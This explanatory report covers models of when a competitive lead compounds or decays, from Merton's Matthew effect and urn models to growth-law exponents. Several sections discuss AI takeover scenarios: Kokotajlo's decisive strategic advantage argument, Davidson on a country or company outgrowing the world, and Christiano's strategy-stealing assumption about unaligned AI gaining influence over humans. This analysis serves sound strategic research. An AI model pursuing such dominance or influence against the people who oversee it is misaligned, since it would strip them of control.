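# Cumulative advantage models: when a head start compounds and when it decays

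## What a head start is and how to measure it

A head start is a lead that one competitor already holds when a comparison begins. It may consist of money, users, machines or knowledge. Sociologists, economists and physicists have built formal models of when such a lead grows and when it shrinks. The simplest models have only two competitors, a leader with 2 units of whatever is being compared and a follower with 1.

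Ten years later, the leader might have 200 units and the follower 10, or the leader might have 21 and the follower 20. The same starting figures can lead to either outcome. Which one to expect depends on how each competitor's growth responds to its own size and on how much passes from the leader to the follower.

Many decisions depend on whether a head start will compound or decay. An investor who pays a high price for a market leader is more or less betting that its lead will compound. A competition authority has to decide whether to act against a dominant firm now or wait for rivals to close the gap unaided. A government whose chip or AI industry is behind must judge whether money can still help it catch up, and a government in front would like to know how much delay its lead allows.

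### Cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how eminent scientists receive disproportionate credit when they collaborate with lesser-known colleagues, or when several people make the same discovery independently. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who have and taking from those who have not. He also extended the idea from credit for single discoveries to how science concentrates resources and talent.

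Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton defined cumulative advantage more fully. Initial advantages in training, position and resources bring successive gains, so the gaps between haves and have-nots widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Merton did not expect them to widen indefinitely, and warned that projecting local exponential growth into the future is notoriously misleading.

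One of the cases in that essay gives an idea of the size of the effect. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in the same journal, from work that they had fully shared, and alternated the order of their names. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first some 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first some 310 times. Lewontin was by then well known among population geneticists, and Hubby was not. The comparison is not a clean one, since Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's the results of applying it, and readers may simply have had more use for the results. (Merton had his own debt of this kind. Much of the 1968 paper rested on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later wrote that it should have carried her name too.)

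The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a probability model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and a ball is drawn at random. A red ball counts as a success and goes back into the urn with another red one. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one success, and (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. If 1,000 of these urns each run until the first black ball is drawn, about 500 never have a success, while about 10 have 99 or more. The urns all started out identical, so very unequal results don't prove unequal merit.

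Unlike Merton's verse, Price's urns reward success without punishing failure, because a year without citations is not an event that makes a paper less likely to be cited the next year. In an older urn scheme, named after the mathematician George Pólya, drawing a black ball, which represents failure, adds another black ball and makes further failure more likely. Similarly, the leader of the two competitors may gain without harming the follower, or it may gain by taking the follower's customers and staff.

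Cumulative advantage, broadly defined, is a process in which being ahead causes further gains relative to others. Sociologists have not always kept to this definition. In a 2006 review, DiPrete and Eirich complained that loose use of the term had led to incorrect estimates, and they separated two meanings. *Intersectionality and Opportunity-Weighted Cumulative (Dis)advantage* (Hale, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) summarises both. In the strict meaning, how much of a single resource someone gains next depends on how much of it they already hold. This can happen directly, as when wealth produces more wealth, or indirectly, as when a scientist's early success brings grants that pay for more research. The broader meaning, which DiPrete and Eirich named after Peter Blau and Otis Duncan's work on social status, includes the lasting effects of belonging to a group. Race, sex or family background,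 for example, can change what a person gets out of the same education, year after year.

Suppose the leader of the two competitors grows faster because its larger sales pay for a larger research budget. If the follower had the same sales, it would grow just as fast. Now suppose the leader grows faster because it is in a country with cheap electricity. Extra sales for the follower would close the gap for a while, but the leader would pull away again. A subsidy that gives the follower a one-time boost therefore makes sense in the first case but is mostly wasted in the second.

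Growth in one party's position is different from growth in the gap between two parties. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, use "cumulative advantage" more narrowly than this report does, only for a person's own upward path, and point out that such paths do not determine whether people draw apart. The gap can widen while both people lose. It can also widen or close while both gain, depending on who gains faster, so even a leader's record growth is not evidence that its lead is growing.

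### Reinforcing and eroding feedback

Feedback is reinforcing when a gain makes the next gain larger, and eroding when a larger lead shrinks faster. Reinforcing feedback occurs when more users make a service more useful, which attracts more users, or when higher revenue pays for a better product. Eroding feedback occurs when followers copy what the leader has shown to work, or when employees leave and take their knowledge with them. Economists call knowledge a spillover when one competitor produces it and another uses it without paying its full cost. Most leads are subject to both kinds of feedback at once, and which kind is stronger can change as the lead grows or shrinks.

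Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. At 10 percent a year, any quantity doubles in a little over seven years. The matching figure for decay is the half-life, the time a quantity takes to fall by half. If a follower closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each year, the gap has a half-life of about six and a half years, so about a quarter of it is left after thirteen years.

Whether a lead compounds under exponential growth depends on the measure used. If a leader with 2 units and a follower with 1 both grow at 10 percent a year, the leader gains 0.2 units in the first year and the follower gains 0.1. The difference between them widens every year, but the leader always has exactly twice as much as the follower. Whether a larger competitor also grows at a higher percentage rate is a separate question, which growth laws address.

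### Four measures of one lead

The **absolute gap** is the leader's level minus the follower's, which is 1 unit in the example. The **ratio** is the leader's level divided by the follower's, which is 2 here. With only two competitors, the ratio also determines their shares of the total, here two thirds and one third. The **calendar lag** is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped growing now.

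The gap and the ratio can be calculated from today's figures alone. Calculating a calendar lag also requires the leader's history, and estimating a catch-up time requires a forecast of the follower's pace. That pace may well exceed the leader's old pace if the follower can copy the leader. The lag and the catch-up time are equal if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed, but otherwise they usually differ.

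Suppose both competitors have doubled every four years so far. The leader had 1 unit four years ago, so the calendar lag is four years, and the follower needs another four years to reach 2 at the same rate. The table shows what happens to this lead in three scenarios. In the first, both keep doubling every four years. In the second, progress speeds up, and the leader doubles every year while the follower doubles every fifteen months. In the third, progress slows, and over eight years the leader adds 2 units and the follower 1.5, each at a steady pace.

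| | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Ratio | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Same pace, after 8 years | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Speed-up, after 5 years | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Slowdown, after 8 years | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6 years | 8 years |

After the speed-up, the leader has four times as much as the follower, up from twice as much, but the calendar lag has halved. After the slowdown, the ratio has fallen, but the lag has grown by half and the catch-up time has doubled. In both cases, whether the lead has grown or shrunk depends on the measure.

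The absolute gap equals the follower's level times (ratio − 1), so if the ratio rises and the follower's level doesn't fall, the gap must rise too. But the gap can rise without the ratio rising, as the slowdown shows. Hale and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for advantages in outcomes such as life expectancy. Cumulative advantage on a relative scale always implies cumulative advantage on an absolute scale, but not the reverse. They cite a study in which an advantaged childhood was associated with nine extra years of active, healthy life for White women and eight for Black women, but the two gains were about the same as a share of active life expectancy.

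*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) calculates how many years countries lagged behind the United States in income and in their use of ten technologies. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's use of personal computers in 2002 matched American use in 1989, a lag of 13 years. A lag does not depend on the units of the thing measured, so lags in electricity and computer use can be compared. This also makes lags useful for AI test scores, where the zero point of the scale is often arbitrary and the ratio of two scores then means little. But the method needs a country that really is in the lead. The United States was not the world leader in mobile phones in 2002, and many countries' lags for that technology came out as zero.

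In income per head, Ireland's lag behind the United States fell from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000 and South Korea's from 183 to 34, while Argentina's rose from 16 to 59. Across 138 countries, those that began furthest behind tended to shorten their lags the most, though the starting lag explained only 12 percent of the variation. Standard tests, however, show no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones over the same years. Comin and colleagues explain that the standard test compares a poor country with the United States of the same period, while the change in the lag compares it with the United States when Americans were equally poor. The United States grew more slowly then, so a country can shorten its lag without catching up to the United States of today.

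A country's lead in technology can shrink by one measure while growing by another. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated when 25 major technologies reached each of 139 countries and how intensively each country then used them. Over two centuries, the delay before a technology arrived shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries used it after it arrived grew. Someone who tracked only arrival dates would have concluded that the West's lead was disappearing. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the changing pattern of adoption accounts for about three quarters of that widening, though this estimate depends on the growth model they used to turn adoption trends into income.

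The choice of measure should depend on what it will be used for. For market power, the ratio is usually best because it determines market shares. A government that wants to know how long only one country will have a dangerous capability needs a forward-looking measure of time. A leader considering a pause should look at the catch-up time.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Choosing the wrong measure of a head start can reverse a conclusion. The clearest example in the literature on AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which he later criticized in detail.

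Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" for a scenario, taken from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI transforms the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world, whether or not the holder tries. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage in a soft takeoff at 30 percent or more. Many people thought this couldn't happen, because progress would be gradual and many projects would share in it.

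Kokotajlo suggested that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The Germany of 1939 would have beaten everyone in 1910, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Such comparisons are thought experiments that set aside practical problems, such as finding fuel for a 1939 army in 1910. On this argument, a thirty-year lead was enough for dominance at the industrial era's pace of progress. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are common in technology.

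Kokotajlo still had to show that a project could keep its head start. He expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. He also did not expect a shortage of money to force a leading project to sell its secrets early, given that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. England tried and failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but secrets leak more from a whole economy than from a single company.

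The flaw was in the inference from a lead today to a lead during the takeoff. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time, and he used a toy model to distinguish the two. In the model, projects discover ideas and can either publish them, which gives them to everyone, or hoard them. Each project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can access.

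Assume first that every project hoards everything. Let the leader have 2,000 ideas and the follower 1,000, and let the constant of proportionality be such that each stock doubles in a year. Three years later they have 16,000 and 8,000. The lead in ideas has grown from 1,000 to 8,000. The follower, however, still needs exactly one year to reach the leader's present level, as it did at the start. In general, if each stock grows at a rate k times its own size, the lag is ln(ratio)/k, and neither the ratio nor k changes. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a highway. The distance between them stretches, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. (His clock-time lead looks forward, to when the follower will have what the leader has now, and the calendar lag looks back. In this version of the model they are equal.)

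Suppose a leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public discoveries and 10 percent from its own laboratory. In this invented example, the leader is 300 ideas ahead and gains 100 a year, while the follower gains the same 90 public ideas and finds 9 of its own. The follower would need about three years to gain 300 ideas, so the leader is about three years ahead. Then all research speeds up tenfold. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the follower 990, so after one year the lead has grown to 310 ideas. But the follower now gains 310 ideas in less than four months. Measured in time, the lead has shrunk by nearly nine tenths, even though the follower stole nothing and the leader never slowed down.

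The two cases differ in the source of the acceleration. When each project uses only its own ideas, the follower speeds up only as its own stock grows, and at each stage it moves as fast as the leader did at that stage. Public ideas speed up both projects at the same moment. To keep a three-year lead at the new pace, the leader would need about 3,000 hoarded ideas, ten times what it had. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

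He concluded that the corrected argument suggested nearly the opposite of his original claim, because the more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to dominate. He still thought one project could dominate, since a leading project attracts talent and investment and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors, but these effects would have to be very strong to outweigh that difficulty. He thought a single company would probably have enough of a lead if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano's doubts were about companies, and he accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war.

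One reader of the review asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas after all. "Maybe," Kokotajlo answered, and called his own model a bit janky on this point. In the invented figures, if dominance takes a lead of 30 years at the old pace, 3 years at ten times that pace and 0.3 years at a hundred times, then it takes a lead of 3,000 ideas in every case. Measured against that fixed threshold, a lead of 310 ideas is growing, and the time to dominance depends on how many more ideas the leader hoards each year than the follower does. If the leader hoards 100 a year and the follower 90, the missing 2,700 or so would take about 270 years. They would take 27 years if the follower found nothing of its own, or less than three if both sides' research ran a hundred times faster. So the correction defeats the original argument but doesn't settle whether a soft takeoff can end in dominance.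 Kokotajlo said the ideas version could be tested by checking whether the number of years needed for dominance has fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year, but he had no such data.

### Questions to answer, in order

1. What outcome is at stake, and which of the four measures does it depend on?
2. Does a larger competitor grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one?
3. Does early success attract further success, and how much of the leader's record would its underlying quality have produced anyway?
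4. Are new adopters locked in to the leading option, and how much does the leader learn simply from producing more?
5. Which of the two gains more from the next investment?
6. How fast does the follower learn from the leader?
7. Over the period that matters, do the forces that widen the lead outweigh those that narrow it?

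## Test whether growth speeds up with size

Two competitors that grow by the same percentage keep their ratio forever. But size often changes the percentage. A large chip maker can spread the cost of a new factory over more chips, which helps it grow faster than a small one. A large company may also have already won the customers who were easy to win, which slows it down. One simple growth law covers both possibilities:

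dx/dt = a·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = a·x^p, x is a competitor's size, dx/dt is its growth rate, a is a constant that stands for everything other than size that helps it grow, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p − 1). When p is 1, the percentage rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. When p is 2, a competitor that doubles in size also doubles its percentage growth rate. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the competitor grows.

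### Solving the law

To solve the equation, put everything that contains x on one side, which gives x^(−p) dx = a dt, and integrate from the starting size x₀. For any p other than 1, the result is

x^(1 − p) = x₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)·a·t

and for p = 1 it is x = x₀·e^(at). Now give the leader 2 units, the follower 1, and both of them a = 0.1.

With p = 1/2, the solution becomes √x = √x₀ + 0.05t. Both square roots rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant and becomes smaller relative to the roots themselves. By time 100 the leader's root has gone from 1.41 to 6.41 and the follower's from 1 to 6. The ratio of their sizes has fallen from 2 to about 1.14, and it keeps falling towards 1. The absolute gap in size still widens, as it does for any p above 0.

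With p = 2, the solution is 1/x = 1/x₀ − 0.1t. The reciprocal of size falls steadily, and when it reaches zero the size is infinite, which is called a singularity. The leader would reach this point at time 5 and the follower at time 10. At time 4 the leader has 10 units and the follower has 1.67, a ratio of 6, and the ratio grows without limit as time 5 approaches. No real quantity can become infinite, so the law must stop holding before then.

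| p | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 41.1 | 36 | 1.14 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 8.3 | 5 |

The calendar lag in each row is the same as at time 0. Growth depends only on current size, so for every p the follower traces the leader's curve after a fixed delay, as Kokotajlo's hoarding projects did in the p = 1 case. Increasing returns can therefore make a leader a hundred times larger than its follower without increasing its lead in time.

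### When a faster follower overtakes

So far both competitors have had the same a. Suppose the follower is better run and has a = 0.12 to the leader's 0.1. With p = 1, it overtakes after ln(2)/0.02, or about 35 time units. With p = 1/2, it overtakes after about 41, and its size relative to the former leader's then settles at (0.12/0.1)^(1/(1 − p)) = 1.44, regardless of the head start. When p is 1 or less, a head start only delays being overtaken by a competitor with a higher a.

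When p is above 1, a head start can decide the whole contest. The solution reaches its singularity at time 1/((p − 1)·a·x₀^(p − 1)), and the follower overtakes only if its own singularity comes first. The winner is therefore whoever has the larger a·x₀^(p − 1), which is the percentage growth rate at the start. A follower with a = 0.12 and p = 2 starts at 12 percent against the leader's 20 percent and never catches up. With a = 0.25, it starts at 25 percent and draws level at time 3.3, when both have 6 units.

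A follower half the leader's size needs an a more than 2^(p − 1) times the leader's, which is 7 percent higher if p is 1.1, 41 percent if p is 1.5 and 100 percent if p is 2. Evidence that p is slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a lead is safe. The requirement also rises with delay. In the p = 2 example, the leader is six times the follower's size by time 4, so a follower that improves only then needs more than six times the leader's a.

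The effect of a one-time subsidy also depends on p. If p is below 1, a subsidy that doubles the follower's size has a shrinking effect on the ratio of the two sizes, just as the leader's head start does. If p is 2, a subsidy that lifts the follower from 1 unit to 2.5 at the outset permanently reverses the result.

### Self-copying molecules

Chemists have found growth with p near 1/2 in molecules that copy themselves. In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short DNA-like strand that replicated without an enzyme, and its numbers grew more slowly than exponentially. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) explain why in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*. A single strand acts as the template for a new one, but the copy tends to stick to the template, and the pair is inert until it separates. Pairing and separation soon balance, and the number of pairs is then proportional to the square of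 the number of single strands. When molecules are plentiful, nearly all of them are in pairs, so the number of single strands is proportional to the square root of the total. Only single strands can serve as templates, so p is 1/2.

In 1989, Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih worked out how this affects competition between types of molecule that share a limited supply. With exponential growth, the type with the highest rate constant displaces all the others, however small its advantage. With p near 1/2, a type that becomes rare grows at a higher percentage rate, so every type persists, an outcome Szathmáry later called "survival of everybody".

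Sakref and Rivoire (2023) give the final ratio in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*. Two types with the same exponent p below 1, in a tank with a steady inflow of raw material, settle at a ratio of (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1 − p)), where k corresponds to a. The same formula gave 1.44 above. With p = 1/2, a type that copies itself twice as fast ends up four times as common, regardless of which type was there first.

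If the exponent is above 1, a newcomer needs more raw material the rarer it is, so an established type is hard to displace. Chemists call this "survival of the first", though as of 2023 no one had demonstrated it in an experiment.

Sakref and Rivoire found that a type with p below 1 can drive out an exponential one if its rate constant is high enough to keep the raw material below the level that the exponential type needs. In their idealised model, the exponential type can never drive out the type with p below 1, whose percentage growth rate rises without limit as it becomes rare. Real molecules have less protection, because at low concentrations single strands seldom meet, so the self-inhibition disappears and growth becomes exponential again.

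Survival of everybody has other exceptions. In the model of Meszéna and Szathmáry, a slower type can coexist with a faster one only if both paired and single strands decay and the slower type's disadvantage is small. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó and colleagues simulated ten types in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 molecules. Large populations and small differences in copying speed favoured coexistence. Cutting the supply of building blocks switched the outcome to survival of the fittest.

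The most important exception for firms and countries arises when growth slows with the total population instead of each type's own. If strands stick to other types as readily as to their own, being rare gives a type no advantage. Each type's percentage growth rate is then a divided by the square root of the total population. Crowding slows every type by the same factor, so the ratio between two types with the same a stays constant, and a type with a higher a eventually takes over.

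The same is true when a market fills up. Slowing growth across an industry doesn't show that the leader's advantage is eroding, because the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's shrinks only if the leader's own size slows its growth. Similarly, if growth speeds up because the whole industry has grown, leader and follower both benefit and the ratio doesn't change.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

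Tom Davidson applied the p = 2 case to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he labelled speculative and tentative. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the post. Davidson assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do physical as well as mental work, so a country could turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour into more output. He thinks there is good reason to expect growth to get faster and faster under these conditions, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much.

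Davidson's charts use the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which is the p = 2 solution with k in place of a. If every country follows this equation separately, the country with the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output. It would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Davidson then considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so growth depends more on the size of a trading bloc than on the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

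Davidson thinks the threshold is within reach. The United States and its allies already exceed it together. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A share of 25 percent obviously can't rise eightfold. But if American output relative to everyone else's went from one to three up to eight to three, the share would be 73 percent.)

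The 50 percent figure depends on both sides having the same a, as they do in Davidson's example, which assumes that the whole world gets the new AI at once. If the leader's AI is better, the threshold is lower. With p = 2, a country with a quarter of world output would outgrow the rest if its a were more than three times theirs. With p = 1.1, an a 12 percent higher than theirs would be enough, although the process would be much slower.

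The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The semiconductor supply chain runs through many countries, and an America that stopped trading would have to rediscover what the Dutch machine maker ASML already knows. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the United States with more than half of the world total. If its output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. The country could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that kept its growth on course. This reply is weaker if the losses are unequal. A bloc that starts with 60 percent of output loses its entire advantage if its output falls to a third while everyone else's falls only to half.

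Davidson takes the third objection, that followers can copy the leader, most seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can study what it sells or publishes. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by copying in this way. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of performance against computing power, was enough on its own to make similar systems much easier to build.

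Stopping this would take a large government effort, because American companies would be competing to sell abroad. AI labour is also most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For instance, Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, so the first advanced robots, and the robots they build, would be in Germany. He can imagine an effort to prevent copying if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is least certain about how fast copying would work after AGI.

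The last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent for splitting again. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Members might also bind themselves with the help of AI, or accept the risk.

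He concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its lead in output might still be temporary, since technology has limits and other countries would catch up once the leader reached those limits. But a country with 90 percent of world output could make its position permanent by claiming 90 percent of the solar system's resources before the others caught up. Those resources are far greater than Earth's, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

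Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. If it began with $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

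Any version of the argument needs growth to keep accelerating for long enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason it might not. If AI helps to build better AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, but each generation probably has a minimum development time. Once development reaches that minimum, growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before.

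Such a limit keeps the ratio finite, but the ratio can still become very large. Two competitors on the same curve stay the same time apart, so their ratio settles at e^(g × lag), where g is the final growth rate and lag is the time between them. In the p = 2 example, the lag is 5, so the ratio settles at about 7 if the growth rate levels off at 0.4 per unit of time, and at about 148 if it levels off at 1.

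### Copying the leader's strategy

Followers can copy strategies as well as technologies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a contest between humans and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with theirs). The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be flexible, like money, so that its holder can decide later how to use it.

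Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. If humans hold 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 percent, the humans can divide into 99 groups that each hold 1 percent and copy what the AI does. By symmetry, every group ends up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99 percent of the influence.

This argument protects only the larger side's share, although it is often taken to mean that anyone can keep their share by copying good strategies. If the follower has 1 unit, a leader with 2 can split into two parts of that size and keep two thirds of the total. When p is below 1, the leader even gains by splitting. In the p = 1/2 example, it reaches 41 units by time 100 if it stays whole and 72 if it splits at the start. Diminishing returns therefore erode a lead only when the leader can't divide itself into parts that grow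 independently. The follower can't reach the leader's size by copying its strategy, so when p is above 1, it can keep its share only by pooling resources with others or buying a stake in the leader.

The assumption can also fail between groups of equal size. Christiano himself notes that AI may be easier to build for goals whose results are easy to check, and that simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Humans are also physically fragile and open to persuasion. Taylor's argument requires a contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If both sides can lose, the side that cares less about destruction can make threats that the other can't credibly make.

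In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected to treating successful copying as the default, partly because people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. He added that people might also fail by handing their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Most of these failures amount to a lower value of a for one side. When p = 1, even a small difference in a eventually decides the outcome.

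### Estimating the growth exponent

The logarithm of the percentage growth rate is ln a + (p − 1)·ln x, so plotting it against the logarithm of size gives a line with slope p − 1. Adding 1 to the measured slope gives an estimate of p. Doubling times provide a quicker check. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, which is half as long if p is 2 and 41 percent longer if p is 1/2.

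The best-known estimate of this kind is for world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate because people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate. They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years. Their result corresponds to p = 2.01, with a statistical error of about 0.01, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

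That day passed three weeks ago. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, then failed because people chose to have fewer children. It gives 47 billion people for the start of 2023, when the true figure was about 8 billion. The narrow margins of error measured how well the curve fitted the past and didn't account for the chance that the law would stop holding.

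Later fits to the same history show how much the analyst's choices matter. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, although they knew that the population growth rate had peaked in 1970. In their fit, centuries of acceleration outweighed the decades after it ended. When they fixed the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, the exponents corresponded to p of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88.

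*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses a simpler test, which is to plot 1/x against time. The plot is a straight line when p is 2. For world population, it is roughly straight from 1800 to 2000 and then bends away from zero. Yakovenko also found a break around 1700, when population growth became about four times as fast, and attributed it to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. In the growth law, the coefficient a quadrupled while p stayed near 2. An analyst who fits one curve across such a break can mistake a rise in a for a high p.

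A single series can't separate the effect of size from the effect of time, because the two rise together. The difference matters for judging a lead, because if a rises for everyone while p stays at 1, both competitors accelerate but the ratio of their sizes doesn't change. A better test compares the leader and the follower at the same date. If the leader is twice as large and grows at 10 percent while the follower grows at 8 percent, then p = 1 + ln(10/8)/ln 2, or about 1.32, provided both have the same a. But the leader may be growing faster because it is the better company. To rule that out, the analyst needs to find changes in size unrelated to quality, such as a windfall, and check whether growth speeds up afterwards.

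All of this is harder with short data series, which are all that AI has. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several shapes to these measurements, including steady growth, accelerating growth and an S-curve with a ceiling. The shapes fit the data about equally well but gave widely different forecasts.

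*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and estimated that a slowdown had already begun, but none had appeared by late 2026. The research group Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines with a break between them predicted the data best. That pattern looks more like a jump in *a*, perhaps from the arrival of reasoning models, than a steady effect of size.

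The estimated exponent also depends on the scale of measurement. A quantity that grows exponentially has p = 1, but its logarithm grows linearly, so it has p = 0. Many AI test scores have no natural scale, so an exponent estimated from them may reflect the scoring method more than the progress.

The last few points in a series have the most influence on p, and they are often the least reliable. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. If p is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. A 20 percent cut in the final value removes about a third of a doubling, more than enough to hide that acceleration in a series with only two doublings. In January, METR (2026) noted that one prominent forecast of AI timelines is highly sensitive to how fast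 the growth of time horizons accelerates, and that there is little data on this. With so few doublings, an analyst should run any forecast of a lead at least twice, once with p slightly below 1 and once with p slightly above it.

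## Test whether early success attracts further success

A growth law gives the same result every time, but in a real market customers arrive one at a time and some early sales depend on chance. If each sale also makes the next one more likely, a few lucky early sales can still matter years later, and urn models can be used to calculate how much.

### Pólya's urn

In Pólya's urn, unlike Price's, a ball of either colour drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. Here, red balls represent the leader and black balls the follower. Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things, according to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007).

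With 2 red balls and 1 black, the next ball is red two times in three, which raises red's share to 3/4, and black one time in three, which lowers it to 1/2. Red's expected share after the next ball is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is its current share. The same calculation works for any numbers of balls, so the expected share never changes.

The actual share of red balls moves around and then settles at a random value, which follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with two red balls and one black, the chance that red's final share is below x is x², so red ends up with a majority three times in four. This is because black never draws level in half of all runs, and in the other half each colour is equally likely to finish ahead once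 they are level.

A start of 20 against 10 has the same ratio and expected share as a start of 2 against 1, but the leader keeps its majority 97 percent of the time. Its final share falls between 52 and 80 percent in nine runs out of ten, compared with 22 to 97 percent for the smaller start. If the leader starts with a share s of N balls, the standard deviation of its final share is √(s(1 − s)/(N + 1)).

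Chance has most of its effect in the early draws. If the urn starts with N balls, a fraction n/(N + n) of the eventual variance (the square of the standard deviation) has appeared after n draws. Nine tenths of it appears within 27 draws if the urn starts with 3 balls, and within 270 if it starts with 30.

*First to reach n game* (2025) uses the fact that the urn produces exactly the same distribution of results as picking one number from a Beta distribution at the start and then letting red win each draw with that fixed probability. A single history therefore can't show whether early success caused later success or whether the winner was better all along.

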